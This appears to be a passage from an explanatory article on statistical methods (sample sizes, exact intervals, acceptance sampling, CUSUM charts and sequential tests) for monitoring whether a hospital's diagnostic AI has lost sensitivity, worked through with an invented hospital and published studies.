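For this reason, *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Dental Expertise in Diagnosing Periapical Pathosis*, which tested ChatGPT-5 on dental X-rays, based its sample size on sensitivity and specificity rather than accuracy. The plan called for at least 100 abnormal and 126 normal X-rays. A hospital can set separate quotas like these only if it can tell which patients have the disease before it draws the sample.

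A study with thousands of cases may also estimate one measure precisely and another imprecisely. The review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* required 10,000 examinations or 100 screen-detected cancers from the retrospective and simulation studies it included. According to the review, 10,000 examinations at 0.5% prevalence yield about 50 cancers, enough to measure the cancer-detection rate to within 0.14 percentage points. Sensitivity is calculated from only the 50 women with cancer, rather than from everyone screened, so if it were 90%, its margin of error would be about eight percentage points.

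Rules of thumb that ignore prevalence are risky for the same reason. In *Empirical approach to sample size estimation for testing of AI algorithms*, Kodenko, Bobrovskaya and colleagues (2024) used results from more than 300,000 mammograms and other X-ray studies to look for the point at which adding cases no longer significantly changed an AI's area under the curve. They settled on a minimum of 400 cases, whatever the mix of diseased and healthy patients. But diseased patients made up 10% to 90% of the samples they tested. Four hundred cases include 40 diseased patients at 10% prevalence but only four at 1%, so the rule probably doesn't extend to rare diseases.

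### Exact confidence intervals

Buderer's formula assumes that the measured sensitivity follows a bell curve. This works well with a hundred diseased patients but badly with five, or when sensitivity is close to 100%. If the AI flags all five diseased patients in a sample, the formula's margin of error is zero, even though five patients are too few to show that the software never misses a case. NIVEDI's *Sample Size Calculator*, from an Indian institute for veterinary epidemiology, also warns that the bell curve works badly for specificities close to 100%.

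An exact confidence interval avoids this by working directly with the probability of each possible count. The usual version, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, excludes a true sensitivity if it would give a count as high as the observed one, or higher, less than 2.5% of the time. It applies the same test to counts as low or lower. When the AI flags five patients out of five, the lower limit L is the sensitivity at which this would happen 2.5% of the time:

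L⁵ = 0.025, so L = 47.8%.

*Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings* (Ambrogio, Verdon and colleagues, 2025) reports this interval for an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs on CT scans done for other reasons. The AI was tested at a large London hospital trust. On one of three scanner models, it caught all five clots in the reference standard, a sensitivity of 100% with an interval from 47.8% to 100%. Five cases are too few to show that the AI worked better on that scanner than on the others.

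A typical sample of 500 scans from the invented hospital includes five diseased patients. If the AI flags four of them, the measured sensitivity is 80%, with an exact interval from 28% to 99.5%. If staff labelled all 10,000 scans and found that the AI had flagged 90 of 100 diseased patients, the interval would still run from 82% to 95%.

Planning with exact intervals requires slightly more cases than Buderer's formula. Bujang (2023), in *An Elaboration on Sample Size Planning*, calculates that measuring a sensitivity of 90% with an interval ten points wide takes 395 patients at 40% prevalence. Of these, 158 have the disease, 19 more than the formula gives. At 1% prevalence, the total would be 15,800 patients.

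Bujang advises against recruiting very large samples merely to show that a test has a sensitivity of 70%. This makes sense for developers of a new test, who can abandon the test if early results are poor. But a hospital that already relies on an AI most needs to know whether its sensitivity has fallen to 70%.

Some hospitals may only need to rule out a low sensitivity, so they can plan from the lower limit of the confidence interval instead of its full width. *Performance of an Artificial Intelligence Program*, a study of software that judges the depth of early stomach cancers, used this approach. The researchers expected a sensitivity of 85% and calculated that they needed 68 cancers of the relevant type for the lower limit to exceed 75%. They doubled the target to 136 to allow for further analyses. At 1% prevalence, finding 68 diseased patients would take about 6,800 randomly chosen scans.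 Working out whether a sample can reliably reveal a fall in performance requires a separate calculation, which also has to consider how often the check would miss one.

### When a sample contains no missed cases

Suppose staff at the invented hospital draw 300 random AI-negative scans and experts find no disease in any of them. The AI could still be missing disease. By the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand proposed in 1983, the 95% upper confidence limit for the share of AI-negative scans with disease is about 3/300, or 1%.

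If r is the true share of AI-negative cases that are missed cases, the chance that n random ones contain none is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−rn) when r is small. The largest r still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3,

upper limit for r ≈ 3 / n.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons reporting a series of operations with no deaths, and limits it to samples of more than 30. The rule puts the whole 5% chance of error on one side. An exact interval that allows 2.5% on each side gives an upper limit of about 3.7 / n.

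With 300 clean scans, the upper limit is 1%. The invented AI leaves 9,415 scans a month unflagged, so at that limit it would miss 94 cases. It correctly flags 90 patients, so its sensitivity could be as low as 90 / 184, or 49%.

Repeating the calculation for other sample sizes shows that the evidence improves slowly as the sample grows. The last column gives the chance of finding no missed cases if the true sensitivity is 90%.

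| AI-negative scans reviewed, none missed | Upper limit for the miss rate | Missed cases a month at that limit | Lowest compatible sensitivity | Chance of a clean sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 282 | 24% | 90% |
| 300 | 1% | 94 | 49% | 72% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 28 | 76% | 33% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9 | 91% | 2% |

A sample of 3,000 with no missed cases would be strong evidence, but staff would almost never get one with this AI. It misses ten patients a month, and about three of them would be in the sample. Staff would then need to calculate an exact confidence interval from the number of missed cases they found. Three missed cases in 3,000 are compatible with a sensitivity from 77% to 98%.

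Some statisticians object to basing decisions on the upper limit. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, point out that it describes a worst case rather than a likely one, and that combining several limits compounds the pessimism. If a hospital reviews 300 AI-negative scans in each of four months and finds nothing, each month gives a limit of 1%. If the AI has not changed, the correct limit for the pooled 1,200 scans is 0.25%.

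When a sample of n AI-negative scans contains no missed cases, Quigley and colleagues suggest 2 / (5n) as the best estimate of the miss rate. For 300 scans this gives a miss rate of 0.13%, about 13 missed cases a month, and a sensitivity of 88%. That is close to the true 90%, but the formula can also greatly overestimate sensitivity. If sensitivity had fallen to 50%, 300 AI-negative scans would still contain no missed cases about one time in five, and the formula would then give 80%. The estimate is useful for comparing risks, but a hospital should not report it without the upper limit.

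*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* proposes expressing what people already know about the risk as a prior probability distribution, and warns that deliberately cautious limits can backfire in later calculations. Prior knowledge could rule out a sensitivity as low as 49%, which would require 184 diseased patients among the 10,000. If the hospital knew from other evidence that prevalence was at most 1.2%, there could be no more than 120, so the AI could have missed no more than 30 and its sensitivity would be at least 75%. But the prior may be out of date, and if prevalence has risen, the assumption will hide missed cases. A prior based on the AI's own validation results is even worse, because using it means partly assuming the performance that staff are trying to check.

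### Three missed cases in London

Ambrogio and colleagues' study shows how much can depend on a small sample of AI-negative cases. The AI flagged 93 of 5,041 scans, and radiologists confirmed clots in 81. They also reviewed 106 randomly chosen AI-negative scans and found three missed clots. The researchers treated all 4,842 unreviewed scans as correct negatives, so they counted only three missed cases and reported a sensitivity of 81/84, or 96.4%, and an accuracy of 99.7%.

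But the 106 scans were a random sample, so the three missed clots among them suggest a miss rate of 2.8% across all 4,948 AI-negative scans. That would mean about 140 missed clots and a sensitivity of 81 / 221, or 37%. The exact confidence interval for the miss rate is 0.6% to 8.1%. If we treat the 81 confirmed clots as fixed, this corresponds to a sensitivity between 17% and 74%, and even the upper end is more than 20 points below the published figure.

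The true sensitivity is probably in the upper part of that range. With 221 clots, the prevalence would be 4.4%, but most earlier studies the researchers cite found between 1.3% and 2.6%. At 2.6%, the AI would have missed about 50 clots and its sensitivity would be 62%. But a higher prevalence is possible, since the trust treats many cancer patients and one study of such patients found 4.0%. The researchers acknowledge they may have undercounted the missed cases because they reviewed only 2.2% of the AI-negative scans.

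By Buderer's formula, about 5,000 scans were enough for a margin of five points. The formula assumes that every one of those scans has a reference label, a condition NIVEDI lists, but the radiologists had time to label only 200.

### When the size of the batch matters

Buderer's formula does not include the number of scans the hospital reads. A random sample of 500 is almost as informative about 100,000 scans as about 10,000, just as a national opinion poll does not need many more people than a city poll. The total matters only when the sample is a large part of it, because the scans that staff have labelled are no longer uncertain.

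The finite-population correction accounts for this. If n₀ is the sample size that the ordinary formula gives and N is the size of the batch, the corrected size is

n = n₀ / (1 + n₀ / N).

Chetverikov and colleagues use an equivalent formula and calculate that estimating a share of about 90% to within five points requires 138 cases. This matches the 139 diseased patients above apart from rounding, but here cases without the disease count too. The correction reduces the requirement to 82 cases for a batch of 200, 122 for a batch of 1,000 and 137 for a batch of 10,000. If the sample is less than a tenth of the batch, the correction narrows the margin of error by about 5% at most, and staff can ignore it.

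Sensitivity depends only on the diseased patients, and the invented hospital has just 100 of these a month. To measure the AI's sensitivity in March to within five points, staff therefore need about 58 of them rather than 139. Finding that many would mean checking about 5,800 scans, which is still more than half the month's total.

The correction is appropriate only if the hospital wants to know how the AI did in March. If staff label every scan, they know exactly how many diseased patients the AI missed that month, but they still don't know its sensitivity for future patients, because another 100 diseased patients might have been easier or harder to diagnose. The hospital should use the ordinary formula to estimate that sensitivity, and the exact interval of 82% to 95% for 90 patients detected out of 100 still applies.

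### A fixed number or a fixed percentage?

The strength of the evidence depends mainly on the number of cases checked. Requiring every site to recheck the same percentage of its cases therefore leaves small sites with very weak evidence, although it seems fair because the work is in proportion to the site's size.

Suppose each site rechecks 3% of its AI-negative scans every month. The invented hospital reviews 282, and if it finds no missed cases, the upper limit for its miss rate is 1.1%. A clinic with the same AI and the same mix of patients reads 500 scans a month, of which about 471 are AI-negative, so it reviews 14. If it also finds no missed cases, its upper limit is 19%. The clinic would need about 21 months to accumulate 300 reviewed scans, and by then a software update may have made the earlier reviews irrelevant.

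To review 300 AI-negative scans in a single month, the clinic would have to open almost two-thirds of that month's AI-negative scans. With such a large share reviewed, the finite-population correction matters. If the review found no misses, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 1% on the miss rate, or about five missed cases in the month. Because only 171 scans would remain unreviewed, the clinic could be 95% confident that the AI missed no more than two. Even two would be a large share of the roughly five diseased patients a month.

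Industrial inspectors compromise by increasing the sample more slowly than the batch. Chetverikov and colleagues applied the Russian version of ISO 2859, a standard for inspecting goods in batches, and got a sample of 125 for batches of 501 to 10,000 and 500 for batches of 10,001 to 150,000. Both samples are too small to measure sensitivity for rare diseases.

Small sites that use the same version of an AI can pool their samples if each site draws its cases at random and staff weight the results by the number of scans each site reads. Twenty clinics that each contribute 15 AI-negative scans have 300 in total. But the pooled result describes the clinics as a group, so it could look acceptable even if the AI fails at one clinic because of an unusual scanner.

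## Can a fixed-size check show that performance has fallen?

A hospital can wrongly pass or fail an AI even if every reference label is right, because the sample may by chance contain unusually many or few errors. For common errors, a check of 80 cases can distinguish very good performance from very bad. To do the same for missed cases of a rare disease, the hospital has to label far more scans or combine the results of many checks.

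### Two numbers and a curve

Factory inspectors faced this problem first. When they can't test every item in a delivery, they test a random sample and accept or reject the whole delivery based on the result. Statisticians call this acceptance sampling. The best-known tables for it grew out of American military procedures from the Second World War, according to *Choosing a Sampling Plan*, a handbook page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

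The simplest plan consists of a sample size n and an acceptance number c. The batch passes if the sample contains c errors or fewer. If q is the true share of errors in a large batch, the chance that it passes is

P(pass) = Σ C(n, m) × qᵐ × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵐ, summed over m = 0, 1, …, c,

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m cases out of n.

The supplier's risk is the chance that inspectors reject a batch that is good enough. In a spot check, this is the chance of a false alarm. The consumer's risk is the chance that they accept a batch that is too poor. If "too poor" means a decline of a stated size, the consumer's risk is 100% minus the power.

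The operating characteristic curve plots the pass probability against the true error rate. With a real sample the curve slopes down, more gently for smaller samples, whereas ideally it would drop from 100% to zero exactly at the limit. NIST's *How do you Choose a Single Sampling Plan?* describes a common way to design a plan, which is to choose two points the curve should pass through and solve for n and c.

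### Eighty cases in Moscow

Chetverikov and colleagues chose their sample of 80 cases roughly as follows. They set the acceptance number at two and looked for a sample size that would fail at most 5% of batches with 1% defects and pass at most 10% of batches with 10% defects. With 50 cases, 11% of the bad batches would pass. With 138 cases, almost no bad batches would pass, but 16% of the good ones would fail, because a larger sample contains more defects and the acceptance number was still two. Eighty cases met both conditions, failing 5% of the good batches and passing 1% of the bad ones.

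The formula also gives the chances for batches in between:

| True share of defects | Chance of passing (80 cases, at most 2 defects) |
|---|---|
| 1% | 95% |
| 2.5% | 68% |
| 5% | 23% |
| 7% | 8% |
| 10% | 1% |

A batch with 5% defects passes the check 23% of the time, so a hospital that considers 5% unacceptable will miss the problem in that share of such batches. A hospital that tolerates up to 10% will get a false alarm in the other 77%. The plan works well only if batches tend to be either very good or very bad.

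A supplier's risk is meaningless without the error rate it refers to. In a second calculation, Chetverikov and colleagues put the supplier's risk of the same plan at 32% instead of 5%. The two figures differ because they refer to different error rates, and 32% is the chance that a batch with 2.5% defects will fail.

Raising the acceptance number along with the sample size makes the curve steeper. With 138 cases and at most three defects, a batch with 1% defects would still fail about 5% of the time, but one with 5% defects would pass only 8% of the time instead of 23%.

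The defects counted under the Moscow plan are technical. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography*, which describes one of the programs in the Moscow project, lists two types: the AI returns no result, or it analyses only some of the four images in a standard mammogram. Staff can see these defects without knowing whether the patient has cancer.

The plan would be a very poor test for missed disease. Suppose the invented hospital's AI stopped working and flagged nobody. It would miss every diseased patient, but only 1% of patients have the disease, so missed cases would make up 1% of the batch and the AI would pass 95% of the time. Counting false positives as errors as well would not help. The AI normally makes errors in about 5% of cases, so it would then fail the check 78% of the time even when working normally.

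### A misread table

Chetverikov and colleagues took two sampling plans from the Russian version of ISO 2859, one with 125 cases and an acceptance number of zero, the other with 500 cases and an acceptance number of one. They describe both as plans for an acceptable quality level of 10%, which appears to be a mistake.

The Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989) explains that a sampling plan should accept the great majority of batches at the acceptable quality level. If that level were 10% defective, a plan that allowed no defects in 125 cases would reject practically every such batch, because the chance of finding none would be 0.9¹²⁵, or about two in a million.

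The Moscow team probably went wrong by reading the column for 0.10% instead of the one for 10%. Their paper puts the supplier's risk at 11.8% for the 125-case plan and 9.02% for the 500-case plan. The formula gives those values when 0.10% of cases are defective, since 1 − 0.999¹²⁵ is 11.8%, and the chance of two or more defects in 500 cases is about 9.0%. The military standard also gives 125 as the minimum sample for a quality level of 0.10%.

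At 10%, the table is much more lenient. QCADVISOR's *AQL* (2023), a vendor's copy of the table, allows 14 defects in a sample of 80 and 21 in a sample of 125. Under the second plan, a batch with exactly 10% defects would pass about 99% of the time, and one with 15% would pass about three-quarters of the time. A hospital that takes a plan from such a table should calculate how often the plan would pass an AI that is clearly too poor. The team calculated the 80-case plan separately, so it does not depend on the misreading.

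Factory sampling also has a different purpose. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (1999) says the system is meant to make suppliers maintain quality through the economic and psychological pressure of rejected batches. A hospital can't undo a month of scans the way a factory can send back a rejected batch, because doctors have already acted on most of the results. A failed check is therefore useful mainly as a warning about the software's future performance and as a reason to look again at past cases.

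### Checking negative results in a leukaemia laboratory

Seheult, Otteson and colleagues (2025) describe an acceptance plan for missed disease in *Clinical Validation and Post-Implementation Performance Monitoring of a Neural Network-Assisted Approach*. Their laboratory at the Mayo Clinic looks for the few leukaemia cells that may remain in a patient's blood or bone marrow after treatment. A flow cytometer measures markers on individual cells, an AI sorts the cells into normal and abnormal, and a technologist reviews and corrects the result. Technologists can easily recheck the cells the AI marks as abnormal, but a missed leukaemia cell could be anywhere among a million others.

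The laboratory reports about 74 negative cases a month, or 444 in half a year. Every month, staff draw 14 of them at random for another expert review, or 84 per half-year. If more than one is a false negative, the laboratory investigates. The aim is 95% confidence that at least 95% of the negative reports are correct.

Because 84 is a large share of 444, the researchers used the hypergeometric distribution, which allows for the fact that each case drawn leaves fewer behind. If K of the 444 reports are wrong, the chance of passing is

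P(pass) = [C(444 − K, 84) + K × C(444 − K, 83)] / C(444, 84).

The first term counts the samples with no wrong report, and the second counts those with exactly one. The batch breaks the standard when K reaches 23, which is just over 5% of 444. With K at 23, the chance of passing is 4.7%, so the plan does what the researchers say. For a very large batch, they would have needed 93 cases.

In the first half-year, from May to November 2024, three senior staff who had not taken part in the original reviews confirmed 83 of the 84 negatives. They found leukaemia in the remaining case, whose cells lacked CD5, a marker that this type of leukaemia usually carries. One failure was within the limit, so the laboratory passed. Based on this sample, the best estimate is that about five of the 444 reports were wrong, but the result doesn't rule out three or four times as many.

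The 84 cases tested the AI and the technologist together. The laboratory learned more about the AI alone by comparing the AI's answers with the final ones for all 874 cases in the period. Technologists had caught 13 positive cases that the AI missed, and five of those also lacked CD5. The random check therefore found a known weakness getting past human review. To check the AI alone, a hospital would have to sample the AI's negative results before anyone corrects them.

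The plan is stricter than the 95% target suggests. If nine of the 444 reports were wrong, about 2%, the laboratory would comfortably meet the target but fail the check 53% of the time. With four wrong reports, it would fail 16% of the time. Staff should know in advance that some investigations will find nothing worse than usual.

Staff analyse the results at the end of each half-year, but they could act as soon as they find a second false negative, because the remaining cases cannot turn the fail into a pass. The Department of Defense's rules for sampling during production also call for rejection as soon as inspectors have found too many defects.

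### The same rule for a rare disease

In the researchers' validation study, more than half of the samples contained leukaemia, so a negative report was far from a foregone conclusion. In the invented hospital, 99% of patients are healthy before the AI looks at anything. If the AI flagged nobody, 99% of its negative results would be correct, well above the 95% standard. It would pass a check of 84 cases with at most one failure about 79% of the time:

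0.99⁸⁴ + 84 × 0.01 × 0.99⁸³ = 0.43 + 0.36 = 0.79.

More cases would not fix this, because the useless AI does meet the standard. The hospital has to base the standard on the sensitivity it wants. At a sensitivity of 80%, the AI would miss 20 patients a month, or 0.21% of its 9,425 negatives. By the rule of three, staff would need about 1,410 AI-negative scans without a missed case to show that the rate is below 0.21%. An AI with the usual sensitivity of 90% would pass this check only 22% of the time. With a higher acceptance number, a sound AI would fail less often, but the sample would have to be even larger.

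### How many diseased patients reveal a fall

Suppose sensitivity falls from S₀ = 90% to S₁ = 80%, which doubles the number of missed cases. The hospital accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants 80% power. If it knows the original sensitivity exactly, the number of diseased patients it needs is approximately

D = [1.645 × √(S₀(1 − S₀)) + 0.842 × √(S₁(1 − S₁))]² / (S₀ − S₁)².

The multiplier 1.645 cuts off the top 5% of a bell curve, and 0.842 cuts off the top 20%. The first term therefore allows for how far an unchanged AI's result may vary by chance, and the second for how far a worse AI's result may vary by chance towards the old value. The answer is 68.9, which rounds up to 69 diseased patients.

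Usually the hospital knows the original sensitivity only from an earlier sample, which has its own error. If both periods have the same number of diseased patients and S̄ is the average of S₀ and S₁, each period needs

D = [1.645 × √(2S̄(1 − S̄)) + 0.842 × √(S₀(1 − S₀) + S₁(1 − S₁))]² / (S₀ − S₁)².

This gives 157 patients in each period, more than four times as many in total. The table shows both results for falls of different sizes, with the number of random scans needed at 1% prevalence in brackets.

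| Sensitivity falls from 90% to | Diseased patients, baseline known | Diseased patients in each period, baseline estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 253 (25,300) | 540 (54,000) |
| 80% | 69 (6,900) | 157 (15,700) |
| 70% | 20 (2,000) | 49 (4,900) |
| 60% | 10 (1,000) | 25 (2,500) |

The invented hospital would have to label every scan for three weeks to detect a fall to 80% against a known baseline. An ordinary audit could detect a fall to 60%, but the formula is too optimistic for a fall that large. With ten diseased patients, an unchanged AI would miss three or more 7% of the time, so the check could signal a decline only at four or more misses, and its power to detect the fall to 60% would be 62%.

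With 69 diseased patients, no whole-number threshold meets the conditions for both false alarms and power. If the check signals at 12 or more missed cases, the chance of a false alarm is 4.0% and the power is 75%. If it signals at 11 or more, they are 8.0% and 84%. A check of 78 diseased patients with an acceptance number of 12, which signals at 13 or more missed cases, meets both conditions, with a 4.5% chance of a false alarm and 81% power.

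A check of 80 random scans at 1% prevalence has almost no power to detect this fall. The chance that the check includes at least one missed case rises only from 8% to 15%. If staff treated one missed case as a signal, they would fail to notice the fall in 85% of checks. If they waited for two, they would hardly ever notice it.

### A fixed limit or a measured baseline

The hospital also has to decide what to test. Dolin and colleagues distinguish between testing whether current performance is below a fixed minimum and testing whether it has dropped by more than a tolerated amount since a baseline period. Testing against a fixed minimum needs fewer cases because only the current result is uncertain. But if the minimum comes from the vendor's validation and the AI was never that good at this hospital, a failed check doesn't show that performance has fallen.

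Either test requires the hospital to specify how large a fall matters. *Monitoring Machine Learning Models* (2023) points out that when a deployed model's quality has dropped only slightly, leaving it alone is often better than using resources to retrain or replace it. Its method also signals improvements, because an unexplained improvement is worth investigating. In a hospital, an apparent rise in sensitivity could mean that reviewers have started to see the AI's answers.

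A limit also does less than people may expect. Suppose the hospital will accept a sensitivity of 80% or more, and its sample has 69 diseased patients. There are three ways to use the limit:

- If the AI fails whenever its measured sensitivity is below 80%, a true fall to exactly 80% leads to a fail about half the time (52%).
- If the AI fails only when the result is strong evidence that the true figure is below 80%, at the 5% level, a fall to exactly 80% leads to a fail no more than 5% of the time. For 80% power against a fall to 70%, the hospital would need 109 diseased patients.
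- If the AI fails whenever there is strong evidence that its sensitivity is below 90%, the calculation above applies. But with a large enough sample, the AI would also fail after a drop too small to matter.

The second rule protects the AI from an unfair fail, while the third gives patients more protection. The third seems better for a disease in which a missed case can be fatal, provided that staff investigate a fail rather than automatically switching the software off.

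### Twelve checks a year

A 5% chance of a false alarm sounds low, but it applies to each check. If the AI never changes and the hospital tests a new sample every month, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

1 − 0.95¹² = 46%.

Over three years it is 84%. A department that investigates several false alarms may well stop taking the checks seriously.

Testing more often makes false alarms more likely. *Who Drifted* (2026), a study of systems that evaluate language models, tried a simple test that compared recent results with a baseline at the 5% level after every new observation. The test gave false alarms in 75% of the unchanged streams from one dataset and 67% from another. In streams with a real change, some of the alarms came before the change. Hospitals would rarely test after every case, but a dashboard that recalculates sensitivity whenever a new label arrives does much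 the same thing.

The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% among the year's checks, allowing each a 0.42% chance of a false alarm. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) warns that such corrections greatly reduce power. In the example, power to detect a fall from 90% to 80% with 69 diseased patients would drop from 80% to about 54%. Restoring 80% power would require 128 diseased patients every month, more than the hospital has.

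Industrial inspectors avoid some false alarms by looking at a run of results. Under the Department of Defense's rules, they switch to stricter inspection when two out of five or fewer consecutive batches have failed. If an unchanged AI fails each monthly check 5% of the time, it has about an 8% chance of meeting that condition in a year, compared with a 46% chance of failing at least once. But waiting for a second failure delays the detection of a real fall. If each check has an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 80% sensitivity, two failures will occur within two months 64% of the time and within three months 90% of the time.

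This rule still discards most of the information in each check. A month with 11 missed cases among 69 diseased patients counts as a pass, just like a month with none, although three months in a row with 11 misses would be strong evidence of a decline.

### Cumulative sum charts

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, keeps the evidence from earlier samples in a running score. E. S. Page described the method in 1954. For the invented hospital, staff could use this version:

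1. Start the score at zero.
2. For each diseased patient in the random sample, add 6 if the AI missed the disease and subtract 1 if it found it.
3. If the score falls below zero, set it back to zero.
4. Signal a decline when the score reaches 24.

At a sensitivity of 90%, ten diseased patients lead on average to nine subtractions of 1 and one addition of 6, a net change of −3, so the score stays near zero. At 80%, the average net change is +4, and the score climbs. Suppose the AI misses the first diseased patient, detects the next four, misses two, detects three, misses two, detects one and misses one. The score after each of these runs is 6, 2, 14, 11, 23, 22 and 28, and the chart signals a decline after 14 patients.

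The values 6 and −1 are not arbitrary. They are close to proportional to the logarithms of how much likelier each result is at 80% sensitivity than at 90%:

- for a missed case, ln(0.20 / 0.10) = 0.69
- for a detected case, ln(0.80 / 0.90) = −0.12.

Resetting the score at zero matters because the AI may work well for years before it declines. Without the reset, the score would drop far below zero during those years, and later errors would have to offset that entire drop before anyone noticed the decline.

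With these settings, the chart gives a false alarm about once every 430 diseased patients on average, and it takes about 46 diseased patients to signal a fall to 80%. If the hospital labels 500 random scans a month, it finds about five diseased patients, so it would have a false alarm about once every seven years and detect the fall after nine or ten months.

With the same 500 scans, a separate monthly check that signals at three missed cases would give a false alarm about once every six years and take over a year to detect the fall. A check that signals at two would detect it in about four months, but would give a false alarm every 11 months. The chart is only a modest improvement over the first rule because five diseased patients a month provide limited information. If the hospital labelled every scan, the same chart would detect the fall in about two weeks.

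Guan and colleagues consider CUSUM effective for subtle, gradual changes, which separate checks are worst at detecting. If sensitivity falls by one percentage point a month, a hospital that compares each month with the one before will never see a noticeable change. A CUSUM chart compares every patient's result with the original 90% sensitivity, so small shortfalls add up. They also cite a study of audio recordings used to detect COVID-19, which applied CUSUM to a measure of change in the AI's input data. This needs no reference labels, but it can't show whether the AI has started to miss disease.

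A run of difficult patients can also push the score up. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend risk-adjusted charts, which compare the AI's results with the performance expected for those cases. Suppose the AI normally misses 30% of very small bleeds, compared with 10% of bleeds overall. If the chart tests for the same relative change in the odds of a miss, missing a small bleed would add 0.49 to the score instead of 0.69, and finding one would subtract 0.32 from it instead of 0.12. The adjustment depends on how accurately the hospital estimates the expected miss rate for each type of case.

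### Tests that allow a look after every case

Sequential tests let staff check results as they come in and stop once the evidence is strong enough. The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, adds up the same logarithms as the chart but has two limits and no reset. If the total reaches ln(0.80 / 0.05) = 2.77, staff conclude that sensitivity has fallen to 80%. If it drops to ln(0.20 / 0.95) = −1.56, they conclude that it is still 90%.

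These limits give about a 5% chance of a false alarm and 80% power, the same as the fixed sample of 69 diseased patients. On average, the test needs about 37 diseased patients if sensitivity is still 90% and 43 if it has fallen to 80%. A check can still need more than 69, so staff can't say in advance when it will end. Abou Mrad and colleagues propose using such tests on disagreements between clinicians and AI in random audits. They note that researchers have applied the tests retrospectively to two British scandals, the deaths of children after heart surgery in Bristol and the murders committed by the family doctor Harold Shipman.

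Wald's test ends with a decision between two values. A hospital that wants to keep looking for years needs a test that stays valid at every look, and a bet is the easiest way to explain how one works. Suppose a sceptic starts with £1 and bets against the claim that the AI's sensitivity is at least 90%. After each diseased patient, her money doubles if the AI missed the disease and shrinks to eight-ninths if the AI found it. If the sensitivity is exactly 90%, her money is multiplied on average by

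0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1.

If the claim is true, she can't expect to profit from betting against it, and by Ville's inequality (1939) her chance of ever reaching £20 is at most 1 in 20. Staff can therefore check her balance after every patient for as long as they like and signal a decline when it reaches £20, with at most a 5% chance of ever giving a false alarm.

Confidence sequences apply the same idea to intervals. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is reliable for only one look at the data, while a 95% confidence sequence has a 95% probability of containing the true value at all looks. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model* compares an ordinary bound with one based on betting, both designed for a 10% chance of a false alarm. Both stayed within that limit when the researchers looked once, but only the betting bound stayed within it under continuous monitoring.

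In *Who Drifted*, a betting test gave false alarms in 3% of the unchanged streams. It detected 97% of the simulated changes in one dataset and between 83% and 100% in the other. The researchers attribute the 83% to the limited number of trusted labels rather than to the method. They had a trusted label for one observation in five, and errors were probably far more common in their data than missed cases are in a hospital with 1% prevalence. A hospital should therefore not expect such high detection rates.

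The sceptic's bet needs about 75 diseased patients on average to signal a fall to 80% if the fall happened before she started. If the AI first works properly for 100 diseased patients, her £1 typically shrinks to about 3p, and after the fall she needs more than 150 further diseased patients to reach £20. A CUSUM chart avoids this delay by resetting at zero, but it can't limit the chance of a false alarm to 5% indefinitely, because any chart that keeps resetting will eventually give one. For an AI in use for years, regular false alarms are probably a smaller problem than the bet's delay.

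These methods can combine samples only while the software and the labelling method stay the same. If the vendor updates the AI every six months, a hospital that labels 500 scans a month will find about 30 diseased patients between updates, but the chart needs 46 on average to reveal a fall to 80%. Staff would often have to restart the score before it signalled the fall.

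## How often should checks be made, given the harm of a failure?

A diagnostic AI that starts to fail goes on missing patients until somebody notices. The harm therefore depends on how long that takes:

extra missed cases = patients per month × prevalence × fall in sensitivity × detection delay in months.

If sensitivity at the invented hospital falls from 90% to 80%, the AI misses 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.10 = 10 more patients a month. The hospital has little influence over its caseload, the disease's prevalence or the size of the drop, but it can detect the drop sooner by checking more often or labelling more cases each time.

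### How long a failure goes unnoticed

Suppose the fall is sudden and lasting, and staff make a check every T months. The fall can happen at any point between two checks, so the next one is T/2 away on average. *Maintenance Theory of Reliability*, an engineering textbook, gives T/2 as the average delay when every check detects the failure. A spot check detects it only with probability P, its power. If the checks are independent, staff need 1/P of them on average, and each one after the first adds a full interval:

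mean delay = T/2 + (1/P − 1) × T = T(1/P − 1/2).

For a fall from 90% to 80%, this gives the following results:

| Plan | Power | Mean delay | Extra missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large check every month | 80% | 0.75 months | 7.5 |
| Large check every quarter | 80% | 2.25 months | 22.5 |
| Large check every year | 80% | 9 months | 90 |
| 80 random scans a month, signal at any missed case | 15% | 6.3 months | 63 |

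A large check here uses about 7,800 random scans, which include 78 diseased patients on average. The plan with 80 scans requires far less labelling, but it would trigger a false alarm about once every 13 months even if the AI had not changed.

Statisticians who design factory inspections use almost the same expression. *Economic Design of X̄ Control Chart Under Measurement Error* adds the time it takes to inspect the sample and find the cause. If a hospital's reference labels take two weeks, the AI misses about five more patients in that time.

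The table also understates the expected harm with large checks, because the formula assumes that every scan in the sample came from after the fall. A monthly check of 7,800 scans covers most of the month, including scans the AI read before the fall. If the fall comes halfway through the month, the first check has only about 39% power to detect it. Allowing for this raises the expected harm with monthly checks from 7.5 extra missed cases to about 12. With quarterly checks, it is about 27 if staff draw the whole sample from the last month of the quarter, and about 37 if they spread it over the quarter. Sampling only the last month is therefore better, although staff would then miss a problem that began and ended earlier in the quarter.

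### Large failures and small ones

A moderate fall in sensitivity can cost more patients than a complete breakdown, because it takes so much longer to detect. Suppose the hospital labels 500 random scans a month and investigates if it finds three or more missed cases:

| Sensitivity falls from 90% to | Extra missed cases a month | Power of each check | Mean delay in months | Extra missed cases before detection |
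|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 2 | 2.3% | 43 | 86 |
| 85% | 5 | 4.0% | 24 | 121 |
| 80% | 10 | 8.0% | 12 | 120 |
| 70% | 20 | 19% | 4.7 | 95 |
| 50% | 40 | 46% | 1.7 | 68 |
| 0% | 90 | 88% | 0.6 | 58 |

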